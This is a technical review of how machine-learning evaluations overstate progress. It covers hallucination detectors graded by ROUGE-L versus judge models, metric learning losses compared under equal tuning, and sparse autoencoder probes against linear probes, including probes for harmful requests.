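Length beats every other detector in the table on both models when answers are graded with ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy comes first on both when the judge grades them. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge hardly changes semantic entropy's AUROC on Llama. On Mistral, it lowers semantic entropy's AUROC by 7 points and that of the single answer's length by 26. Mistral tended to give long answers despite instructions to be brief. On real search queries, ROUGE-L counted 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while the judge counted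 39.0%.

The abstract reports drops of "up to 45.9%". This figure refers to Mistral's perplexity on those queries, where AUROC fell from 85.2% to 58.4%. It is the drop divided by the new value; relative to the original value, the drop is 31%. Since guessing achieves 50%, the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

A judge model can be wrong too. On 200 answers rated by people, agreement with the human ratings was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The researchers had selected cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE-L fails in ordinary use. Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers and also found that judge models agreed best with people. They warn that using the same model as the judge and inside a detector could introduce a new shared bias.

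### How much length can detect

*The Illusion of Progress* also claims that simple statistics on answer length can rival complex detectors. The best evidence comes from prompts with five example answers, which encourage short replies. Under the judge's labels, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 77.3% on Llama and 73.2% on Mistral, compared with 75.1% and 71.3% for the best length statistic. That statistic also beat Eigenscore on both models.

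But the best statistic was the spread of lengths on Llama and the average length on Mistral, so a user would have to know in advance which to use. With average length on both models, semantic entropy is ahead by 5.2 and 1.9 points. Both statistics also require sampling ten answers, which accounts for most of the compute semantic entropy needs. The length of a single answer takes much less compute to measure, but it scored only 67.1% and 69.3%.

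In a broader comparison of eight methods, four models and four datasets, Santilli and colleagues found that the length of a single answer was a competitive predictor of errors when word overlap determined which answers were correct, but the worst when judge models did. Length is therefore a useful check on a benchmark, but semantic entropy detects something about errors that length does not. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also found that semantic entropy was the strongest single method on trivia and biomedical questions, though it requires generating several extra answers and comparing their meanings.

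*The Illusion of Progress* also treats a detector's correlation with answer length as a sign that the detector may be measuring little else. For Eigenscore, the correlation was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. But wrong answers tend to be longer, so even a perfect error detector would correlate with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of correctness for a detector based on the model's confidence in the first token. On one dataset, controlling for whether the answer was correct shrank the correlations with length from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, some dependence on length remained, with correlations as strong as −0.18.

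Researchers have begun to include answer length as a simple check. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) lists it among its standard baselines, along with perplexity.

### Answers in the prompt

Fixing the labels does not help if the benchmark reveals the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple measure of word similarity between the two answers reached an AUROC of 98% without access to the language model. A detector that does equally well there may only be picking up differences in wording.

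Most detectors did little better than guessing on HaluBench and RAGTruth, the two datasets with freely generated answers. The exceptions were probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, which reached about 91% on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from supplied documents, every method, including semantic entropy, scored between 43% and 57%. Semantic entropy's success on short factual questions may not extend to answers that misreport a source.

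Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 12 models but ran all 22 detectors on only one of them, so these results are less conclusive than the number of models suggests. RAGTruth also contributed only 500 answers, of which 100 were held out for testing. With about 31 hallucinations among those 100, the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is about 6 points, so the test could easily miss a detector whose true AUROC is 60%.

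## Metric learning losses from 2006 to 2019 under equal tuning

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training aims to place embeddings of the same class close together and embeddings of different classes far apart. Metric learning is not a safety method, but it can handle classes absent from the training data because it compares images with each other instead of sorting them into a fixed list of classes. For example, a face-recognition system can determine whether two photographs show the same person without having trained on that person. If it finds no close match, it can label the face as unknown, which is another approach to open-set recognition.

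Many metric learning papers of the late 2010s claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tuned old and new methods equally and found much smaller differences. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss did as well as any later method. On cars and products, the best later methods still led by 3 to 4 points, although newer studies suggest part of this lead depends on training with small batches.

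### The contrastive and triplet losses

The contrastive loss looks at pairs of images:

L_contrastive = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between the embeddings of two images of the same class, d_n is the same distance for two images of different classes, and [z]₊ is max(z, 0). The loss penalises same-class pairs that are further apart than m_pos, which is often set to zero, and different-class pairs that are closer together than m_neg.

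The triplet loss looks at three images at a time. It compares an anchor image with a positive (another image of the same class) and a negative (an image of a different class):

L_triplet = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The loss is zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin m.

Suppose the embeddings of two photographs of one sparrow species are 0.40 apart, and a finch is 0.45 from the first. With thresholds of 0 and 0.5, the contrastive loss is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. With a margin of 0.1, the triplet loss is 0.40 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.05. If training moves the finch out to 0.60, the contrastive loss falls only to 0.40, because it still penalizes the distance between the sparrows. The triplet loss falls to zero, because the finch is now farther from the first sparrow than the second sparrow is by more than the margin. With a margin of 1, the triplet loss would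 still be 0.80. Researchers usually rescale embeddings to length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart, and a margin of 1 then requires a gap of half the largest possible distance.

The contrastive loss applies the same thresholds to every class, although some classes vary more than others. The triplet loss can in theory allow for this variation, since it only compares distances from the same anchor. With either loss, many randomly chosen pairs or triplets already satisfy the loss's condition, so the network learns nothing from them. Researchers therefore often search for informative ones, a process called mining.

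### What later losses change

ArcFace, developed for face recognition, learns a direction for each training class and classifies an image by the angle θ between its embedding and each direction. During training, it adds a margin m to the angle for the correct class, replacing cos θ with cos(θ + m). Suppose an embedding is 40° from the correct direction and 50° from another. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.64, so the image is classified correctly. With a margin of 20°, the first cosine drops to 0.50, below 0.64, and the network has to move the embedding closer to the correct direction. After training, researchers discard the class directions and compare embeddings with each other. CosFace is similar but subtracts the margin from the cosine. Normalised softmax has no margin and is ordinary classification with class directions of length 1.

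The multi-similarity loss compares images with each other, like the contrastive loss. It uses all the pairs in a batch and weights each pair by how similar its two images are, relative to other pairs that share one of those images, so that training concentrates on the difficult pairs.

### A weak baseline from 2016

Musgrave and colleagues examined the results tables in the papers that introduced the newer methods. Many claimed a relative improvement of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, and the improvements over the triplet loss approached 50%. The improvements were this large because the papers reported extremely low scores for the two older losses.

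Some of the low scores seem to come from one paper. In *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (2015, published at a conference in 2016), Song, Xiang and colleagues introduced a loss that uses every pair in a batch. For comparison, they trained the contrastive loss on separate pairs and the triplet loss on separate triplets. A batch of 128 images thus gave the contrastive loss 64 of the 8,128 possible pairs, and a batch of 120 gave the triplet loss 40 triplets.

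Song and colleagues described this difference openly, since using the whole batch was their main idea. But the contrastive loss can use all the pairs too. Their comparison therefore showed the combined benefit of more pairs and a new formula, and later papers cited the low scores as if they measured the contrastive formula alone.

Song and colleagues also set the margin to 1.0 for every method, whereas Musgrave and colleagues found that the best triplet margin tends to be around 0.1. The two values are not strictly comparable, because Song and colleagues squared the distances and do not mention rescaling embeddings to length 1. But they report no search for a better margin. Most later papers cited their scores instead of reimplementing the old losses.

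### Unequal networks and an uninformative metric

Other differences favoured newer methods. Metric learning usually starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and some pretrained networks are already much better than others at matching images. The usual measure is Precision@1, also called Recall@1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. Musgrave and colleagues measured it for pretrained networks on three standard datasets before any metric learning: CUB200 (200 bird species), Cars196 (196 car models) and Stanford Online Products (about 120,000 photographs of some 22,600 products).

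| Dataset | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 | BN-Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 41.1% | 48.7% | 51.1% |
| Cars196 | 33.9% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| Online Products | 45.2% | 52.9% | 50.7% |

A widely cited 2017 paper claimed large gains for a ResNet50 model over methods that used GoogLeNet. On these figures, ResNet50 started 8 to 10 points ahead. Embedding length also differed between papers, and longer embeddings usually score higher. Some papers described simple image cropping, but their released code used a more elaborate method that reduces overfitting. The code for one 2019 paper froze the batch normalisation parameters. A comment in the code credited this with a 2-point gain on CUB200, but the paper did not mention freezing them.

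In most papers, researchers used no validation set. They trained on the first half of the classes, checked accuracy on the other half at regular intervals, and reported the best result. Few papers gave confidence intervals, although the claimed gains over the previous method were often only a few points.

Normalised mutual information (NMI), a common metric that measures how well clusters of embeddings agree with the true classes, was almost useless on Online Products. Networks with random weights scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 on that dataset, but only 14 to 24 on the other two. NMI is not corrected for chance agreement, which is high when there are thousands of classes. The Online Products test set has 11,316 classes, with about five images each.

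As their main measure, Musgrave and colleagues used mean average precision at R (MAP@R), which needs no clustering. For an image whose class has R other members, it examines the R nearest neighbours:

MAP@R = (1/R) Σᵢ P(i)

P(i) is the share of correct images among the first i neighbours if the i-th is correct, and zero otherwise. If R is 10 and only the first and tenth neighbours are correct, MAP@R is (1 + 0.2)/10, or 12%. Precision@1 is 100% in this case, the same as if all ten were correct.

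### An equal search for every loss

Musgrave and colleagues compared 13 losses, testing one of them both with and without its own mining method. All 14 methods used the same BN-Inception network, image cropping and batch size of 32. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, each with four-fold cross-validation. They split the training classes into four groups and validated on each group in turn after training on the other three, so the validation classes, like the test classes, were always new to the network. The search alone required 8,400 training runs.

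They then trained each method ten times with its best settings. The table gives Precision@1, with 95% confidence intervals, for embeddings that join the outputs of the four networks from cross-validation.

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | – | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 0.2 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 0.4 | 72.7 ± 0.3 |
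| Normalised softmax | 2017 | 65.7 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 0.3 | 75.7 ± 0.2 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 ± 0.3 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 75.8 ± 0.1 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 ± 0.3 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 76.2 ± 0.3 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 72.6 ± 0.3 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 ± 0.3 | 85.1 ± 0.3 | 74.5 ± 0.2 |
| Multi-similarity with mining | 2019 | 67.7 ± 0.2 | 83.7 ± 0.3 | 75.1 ± 0.2 |

On CUB200, the contrastive loss has the highest score of all 14 methods, but its lead over the next best is within the noise. By MAP@R, CosFace is ahead of it by 0.2 points, which is also negligible. On the other two datasets, the largest relative improvements over the contrastive loss are 4.6% and 4.2%, far below the 100% that many papers claimed.

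### How flat the line is

Musgrave and colleagues plotted accuracy against year of publication and described the trend as "a relatively flat line". That description is fair compared with the steep rise in published scores, and it fits the CUB200 results. But ArcFace leads the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on Cars196 and 3.1 on Online Products, several times the width of the confidence intervals. On Cars196, ArcFace makes a fifth fewer errors than the contrastive loss. The gaps in MAP@R are also about 3 points on both datasets, with the multi-similarity loss best on Cars196.

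The intervals include variation from repeating the training with the chosen settings, but not from repeating the search for those settings, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because all five classification losses in the study, including normalised softmax and ArcFace, beat the contrastive loss on both datasets.

Much of the surviving gain comes from normalised softmax, a simple change that adds no margin. It accounts for 2.6 of ArcFace's 3.1 points on Online Products and 1.4 of its 3.7 on Cars196. Metric learning papers had consistently left face-recognition losses such as ArcFace and CosFace out of their comparisons, so the field had not been testing two of the strongest methods in the table.

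FastAP's poor scores came partly from the shared settings. FastAP trains the network to better rank all the other images in a batch by their distance from a given image. Each batch here held four images from each of eight classes, so FastAP could rank only 3 images of the same class and 28 others. When Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size to 256 on CUB200, FastAP's accuracy rose significantly and matched the rest, while the other results hardly changed. They did not report the same test on Cars196 or Online Products, where the gaps were larger. Their search treated all the losses equally but was incomplete, because they fixed the network's learning rate.

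### A concurrent study with better sampling

Roth, Milbich and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020). They trained 14 losses on a ResNet50 and averaged five runs of each. They tuned each loss with small grid searches around the published values, which was less thorough than the tuning by Musgrave and colleagues. But they compared four ways of choosing triplets, whereas Musgrave and colleagues tested a mining method only with the multi-similarity loss.

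Semihard sampling picks negatives that are close to the anchor but farther from it than the positive. Distance-weighted sampling, from 2017, picks a mix of easy and hard negatives. The margin loss is a contrastive loss that learns, during training, the distance separating near pairs from far ones. The table gives Recall@1.

| Loss and sampling | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
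| Triplet, random | 58.5% | 70.6% | 67.9% |
| Triplet, semihard | 60.1% | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| Triplet, distance-weighted | 62.9% | 79.1% | 77.4% |
| Contrastive, distance-weighted | 61.5% | 75.8% | 73.2% |
| Margin, distance-weighted | 63.1% | 79.9% | 78.4% |
| ArcFace | 62.7% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

Changing only the way triplets are sampled raised the triplet loss's scores by 4.4 points on CUB200, 8.5 on Cars196 and 9.5 on Online Products. With distance-weighted sampling, the best method, it nearly ties with ArcFace on all three. It had trailed ArcFace by more than 6 points on Cars196 in the experiments of Musgrave and colleagues, so they may have left one of their two classic baselines too weak. However, because distance-weighted sampling is a newer idea, the comparison supports the old loss formula but not the method as researchers used it in 2006.

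The two studies disagree about the old losses, with the contrastive loss beating the triplet loss on every dataset in one and losing to it on every dataset in the other. Roth and colleagues conclude that the methods perform much more alike than the literature suggests. Their results support this better for birds and cars than for products, where the contrastive loss trails the margin loss by 5.2 points and the standard deviations are below 0.1.

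They also found that weight decay could change results by up to a relative 5%, depending on the loss and dataset, yet many papers did not report it. A new regularisation technique helped the contrastive loss even more, raising its score on Cars196 from 75.8% to 81.1%, above unregularised ArcFace. The technique occasionally swaps positive and negative examples during training, which stops the network from discarding features that might distinguish new classes. It did not improve the triplet loss on Online Products.

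### Newer networks and larger batches

Later studies repeated such comparisons with stronger pretrained networks. In *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025) tried 34 losses in preliminary tests, tuned the learning rate for each, and compared the best 12 on DINOv2. On CUB200 and Cars196, the choice of loss mattered little and the results were noisy. On CUB200, DINOv2 did about as well without further training.

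On harder datasets, the ranking depended on the batch size. Classification losses such as ArcFace worked well with small batches, but losses that compare images with each other overtook them at batch sizes of around 256 to 512. This could plausibly explain part of ArcFace's lead on Online Products in the 2020 study, where every batch had 32 images. At every step, ArcFace compares an image with the directions of all the training classes, while the contrastive loss compares it only with images from the few classes in the batch.

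Berton and colleagues found that classification losses need two very different learning rates, about 0.000001 for the network and about 1 for the class directions. Using the lower rate for both often reduced MAP@R by more than 10%. Training every loss with the same single learning rate would therefore put classification losses such as ArcFace at a severe disadvantage.

Poor tuning may have distorted the results of *Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven losses by training a small network on top of a frozen vision transformer, and reports one learning rate, 0.0001, for all of them. On Cars196, ArcFace had a Recall@1 of 13.0%, against 31.6% for the contrastive loss and 42.9% for the best method. ArcFace's embeddings had almost collapsed to a single point on several datasets, and the researchers suspect a mismatch of scale. They also set the triplet margin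 to 1 or 2, though embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. These results are weak evidence of how the losses would compare if each were tuned well.

*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) gives the older losses a better chance. It proposes a new loss, gSAP, and compares it with seven others using DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and batches of 1,000 images. For every loss, the researchers tuned the main settings in ten trials on held-out training data and repeated the whole process with three seeds. The table gives two measures on Online Products. Global average precision ranks all pairs of images in one list, so it also tests whether a single distance threshold works for every image.

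| Loss | Recall@1 | Global average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 85.3% | 53.7% |
| Triplet | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| ArcFace | 82.7% | 50.3% |
| Multi-similarity | 86.6% | 57.3% |
| mSAP | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| gSAP | 86.8% | 58.9% |

ArcFace was 3.1 points ahead of the contrastive loss in 2020 but is now 2.6 points behind in Recall@1. The larger batch probably contributed to this reversal, but the network also changed, and the hyperparameter search may not have covered the separate learning rate that ArcFace needs.

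gSAP is no better by Recall@1 than mSAP, a 2020 loss that improves the ranking for each image separately. gSAP's gain appears only in global average precision, the quantity it optimises. That metric matters when a system must reject unknown classes, because the system needs one threshold for all inputs. In a test of recognising individual animals, gSAP separated known from unknown animals with an AUROC of 88.2%, against 87.4% for mSAP tuned in the same way.

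The same paper still includes a table of copied scores, in which mSAP has a published Recall@1 of 80.1% on Online Products with a ResNet50, and gSAP reaches 83.3% with the same type of network and batches of 4,000 images. gSAP leads the copied score by 3.2 points, but the two losses were level when the researchers tuned and trained both themselves on DINOv3.

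## Sparse autoencoder probes against logistic regression

Like the embeddings in metric learning, a language model's activations are long lists of numbers computed from the input. A simple classifier called a linear probe can often use them to predict what a text is about or whether its writer intends harm. Some researchers hoped to improve on linear probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which convert the activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any one time.

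Two studies from 2025 found that probes built on SAE features did no better overall than well-tuned probes on the raw activations. A third found that simple methods also beat SAEs at detecting chosen concepts and steering a model towards them, although most of the gap in detection came from how the study picked SAE features. SAEs may still be useful for finding patterns nobody knew to look for.

### Linear probes

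Each layer of a language model computes a vector of typically a few thousand numbers for every token. To train a probe for harmful intent, a researcher runs the model on prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and saves the vector x from one layer. The last token is a common choice, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. Logistic regression then fits one weight to each number in x:

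P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training fits the weights w and the offset b so that the probe assigns high probability to each prompt's correct label, usually with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. The trained probe takes almost no extra compute to run, since the language model computes x anyway.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which has an encoder and a decoder:

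z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes the features z. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Training requires no labels and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_j |z_j|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly.

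Suppose a model represents three concepts with two activations, using directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A text that expresses only the first concept, with strength 2, gives x = (2, 0). An encoder that takes the dot product of x with each direction gets 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 · (1, 0), which is exactly x. If the text expresses the first two concepts, each with strength 2, x is (1, 1.73) and the features are 1, 1 and 0, so the right concepts are active but at half their strength. Such interference is less of a problem if few concepts are active at once.

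After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to legal terms and another to DNA sequences.

A probe on raw activations has to fit thousands of weights, so with few examples or many wrong labels it can easily learn chance patterns in the training data. If an SAE had features for harmful intent, or for the few concepts that make it up, a probe would only have to find those features. Researchers hoped such a probe would need fewer examples, tolerate wrong labels and keep working under distribution shift. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset.

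### Four difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether a sentence was grammatical, or whether one sentence followed from another. They used the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the five researchers had helped build the SAEs for Gemma, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

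Kantamneni and colleagues applied five baseline methods to raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each method and chose the one with the best validation AUROC. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features.

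They call their comparison a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the baseline with the best validation AUROC and measured its test AUROC. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. The change in test AUROC measures what a practitioner gains from having SAE probes available. It can be negative, because an SAE probe can have the best validation AUROC but a lower test AUROC than the baseline it replaced.

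This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. This requirement fails when labels are wrong or the distribution shifts, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression in those two conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average AUROC |
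| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

With ample data, validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. In the difficult conditions, it picked one on up to 40, but average performance still did not improve.

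An SAE feature can fail under distribution shift. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 99%. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 64% because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. They also tried dropping features that a language model judged irrelevant to the task. This raised AUROC by 2.4 and 5.2 points on two tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it.

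Two design choices bias the comparison in opposite directions. Kantamneni and colleagues probed layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post by Kantamneni and Engels, objected that some concepts may have clear features only at other layers. A probe on raw activations can make up for this by combining many weak signals, which a probe limited to a few SAE features can't do. The researchers also chose which SAEs to include by their average test scores, which slightly favours the SAEs.

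### How weaker baselines would have shown a gain

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why Bricken and colleagues had found an advantage for SAE probes. The earlier study used each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, instead of its value at the last token. This makes sense for SAE features because, if one stands for weapons, its maximum shows whether weapons came up at all. The baseline also used the maximum of each raw activation, but a raw activation usually has no such meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking its maximum worked poorly.

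A better baseline learns which tokens to look at. If x_t is the activation vector at token t, it computes

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Training fits both q, which decides how much each token counts, and v, which measures the property itself.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6% while the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also learn which tokens to use. The paper says it used 60 datasets for this test, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the counts are small either way. Gallifant and colleagues also reported that SAE probes using all tokens beat the baselines on safety-relevant data, but their baselines used only one token.

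Kantamneni and Engels write in their blog post that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results misled them more than once. On some very noisy datasets, SAE probes seemed to do better when the researchers compared the best test score of each type of probe. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell which probe would be better, so the apparent wins were probably luck.

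They also thought at first that only SAEs could reveal flaws in a dataset. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, one SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 82%, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Neel Nanda, the senior researcher on the project, suggested running an ordinary logistic regression probe over unrelated text. The probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, which exposed the same flaw.

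SAE probes kept one advantage over logistic regression. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels they checked. On these apparently mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. It seems to have been less affected by the wrong labels, which makes it useful for finding them but did not make it a better classifier.

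### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar negative results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on other datasets. Some test prompts hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak, a text designed to trick a model into complying. Others contained harmful wording but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters. These jailbreaks and innocent instructions differed from those in training.

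The linear probe had an AUROC of 100% on the training and validation data and 99.9% on the shifted data. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes using about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted data. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up misleading cues.

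They suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too few conversations, so they trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On ordinary test data, these probes scored about 0.2 AUROC points lower than probes on the original activations. On shifted data, they scored 4.8 points lower with the original SAE and 3.9 points lower with one trained further on chat data. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly under the shift.

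The linear probe was almost perfect, so an SAE probe could at best have matched it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SAEs are unnecessary for this task, but it could not have shown an advantage for them. The linear probe also benefited from an SAE. While checking their data, the researchers found that one of the SAE features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other misleading differences before the final test. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers of malicious prompts can also learn such shortcuts through SAE features, so using these features does not by itself prevent the problem.

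SAE features can also predict a model's errors, but only about as well as the raw activations do. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) predicted when GPT-2 small would fail at a simple language task. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 92.9% on the 768 raw activations, 93.3% on all 24,576 SAE features and 92.7% on the best 100 features. The best single feature reached 83.9%, so one readable feature carried much of the signal.

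Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority after this project and parallel negative results from other groups. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on concept detection, which is recognising texts about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and on steering, which is making a model bring the concept into its answers. They drew 500 concepts for each of four test settings from published descriptions of SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that expressed each concept. Supervised methods got 144 labelled examples per concept, half of which expressed it.

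The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones:

w = mean(x⁺) − mean(x⁻)

The method detects the concept by computing x · w, and steers the model by replacing x with x + αw as the model generates text, where α sets the strength. For an SAE, Wu and colleagues used the feature whose published description matched the concept. They also tried choosing the feature that best separated the labelled examples, because the other methods had access to those examples.

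A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 92.9% | 0.894 |
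| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 94.0% | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 69.5% | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 91.7% | 0.157 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 91.4% | – |

Difference-in-means leads the SAE in detection by 24.7 points when the SAE feature is chosen by its published description, but by only 2.5 points when it is chosen using the labelled examples. About 90% of the gap therefore came from poor descriptions, and the SAE was the weakly tuned method in this comparison. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The score for word counts suggests that the artificial texts were easy to classify, since that method does not use the language model's activations.

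Labelled examples did not help the SAE steer, and prompting steered better than every method that alters activations. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily induce it.

In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that SAEs steered nearly as well as the LoRA baseline when supervision was used to select and label the features. LoRA scored 0.615 in the original comparison, so SAEs at that level would be well ahead of difference-in-means but still behind prompting. Their result supports the view that poor feature selection had held SAEs back, but their method gives up the advantage of working without labelled examples.

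### Searching for unknown concepts

In all these tests, the researcher names a concept and provides examples of it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that the researcher has not named in advance. An auditor might use them to find what biases a model, and a medical researcher might use them to find what predicts an illness. A supervised probe cannot start on such a task until someone supplies labels.

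The question marks that Smith and colleagues found are a small example of such a discovery. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar flaw using logistic regression, so claims about discovery need strong baselines too. Their method shows only the strongest pattern a probe relies on, and Kantamneni and Engels think it would miss a misleading cue that ranked second or third. They also found the existing tools for browsing SAE features much easier to use.

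In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. He argued that the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse SAE probe would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

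Marks sees more promise in using SAEs to remove a known but unwanted cue when no data isolate it. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without gender labels. He concedes that simply deleting gendered words also works well there, which weakens the evidence that the method would succeed on harder cases.

### Artificial data and random features

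Artificial data can partly settle the dispute between Marks and the DeepMind team, because researchers know the true features of activations they generate. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), each property to be detected is one of these features, so a perfect SAE would have a feature for it. The best SAE reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.88, against 0.974 for logistic regression. Here the gap comes from flaws in the SAEs, since the concepts are real by construction. However, the logistic regression probes had far more labelled data than usual, drawn from a sample of two million activations, and the test covered only the 4,096 most frequent features.

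Korznikov and colleagues also generated activations from known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features.

The experiments on real language models compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. One kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder's. The third let the decoder's directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to the starting directions at 0.8 or higher. Classifiers that used only the most relevant feature were 69% accurate with the constrained SAEs and 72% accurate with fully trained ones, compared with 50% for guessing. With more than 70,000 features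 in an SAE, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a good score on this test does not show that training has found meaningful features.

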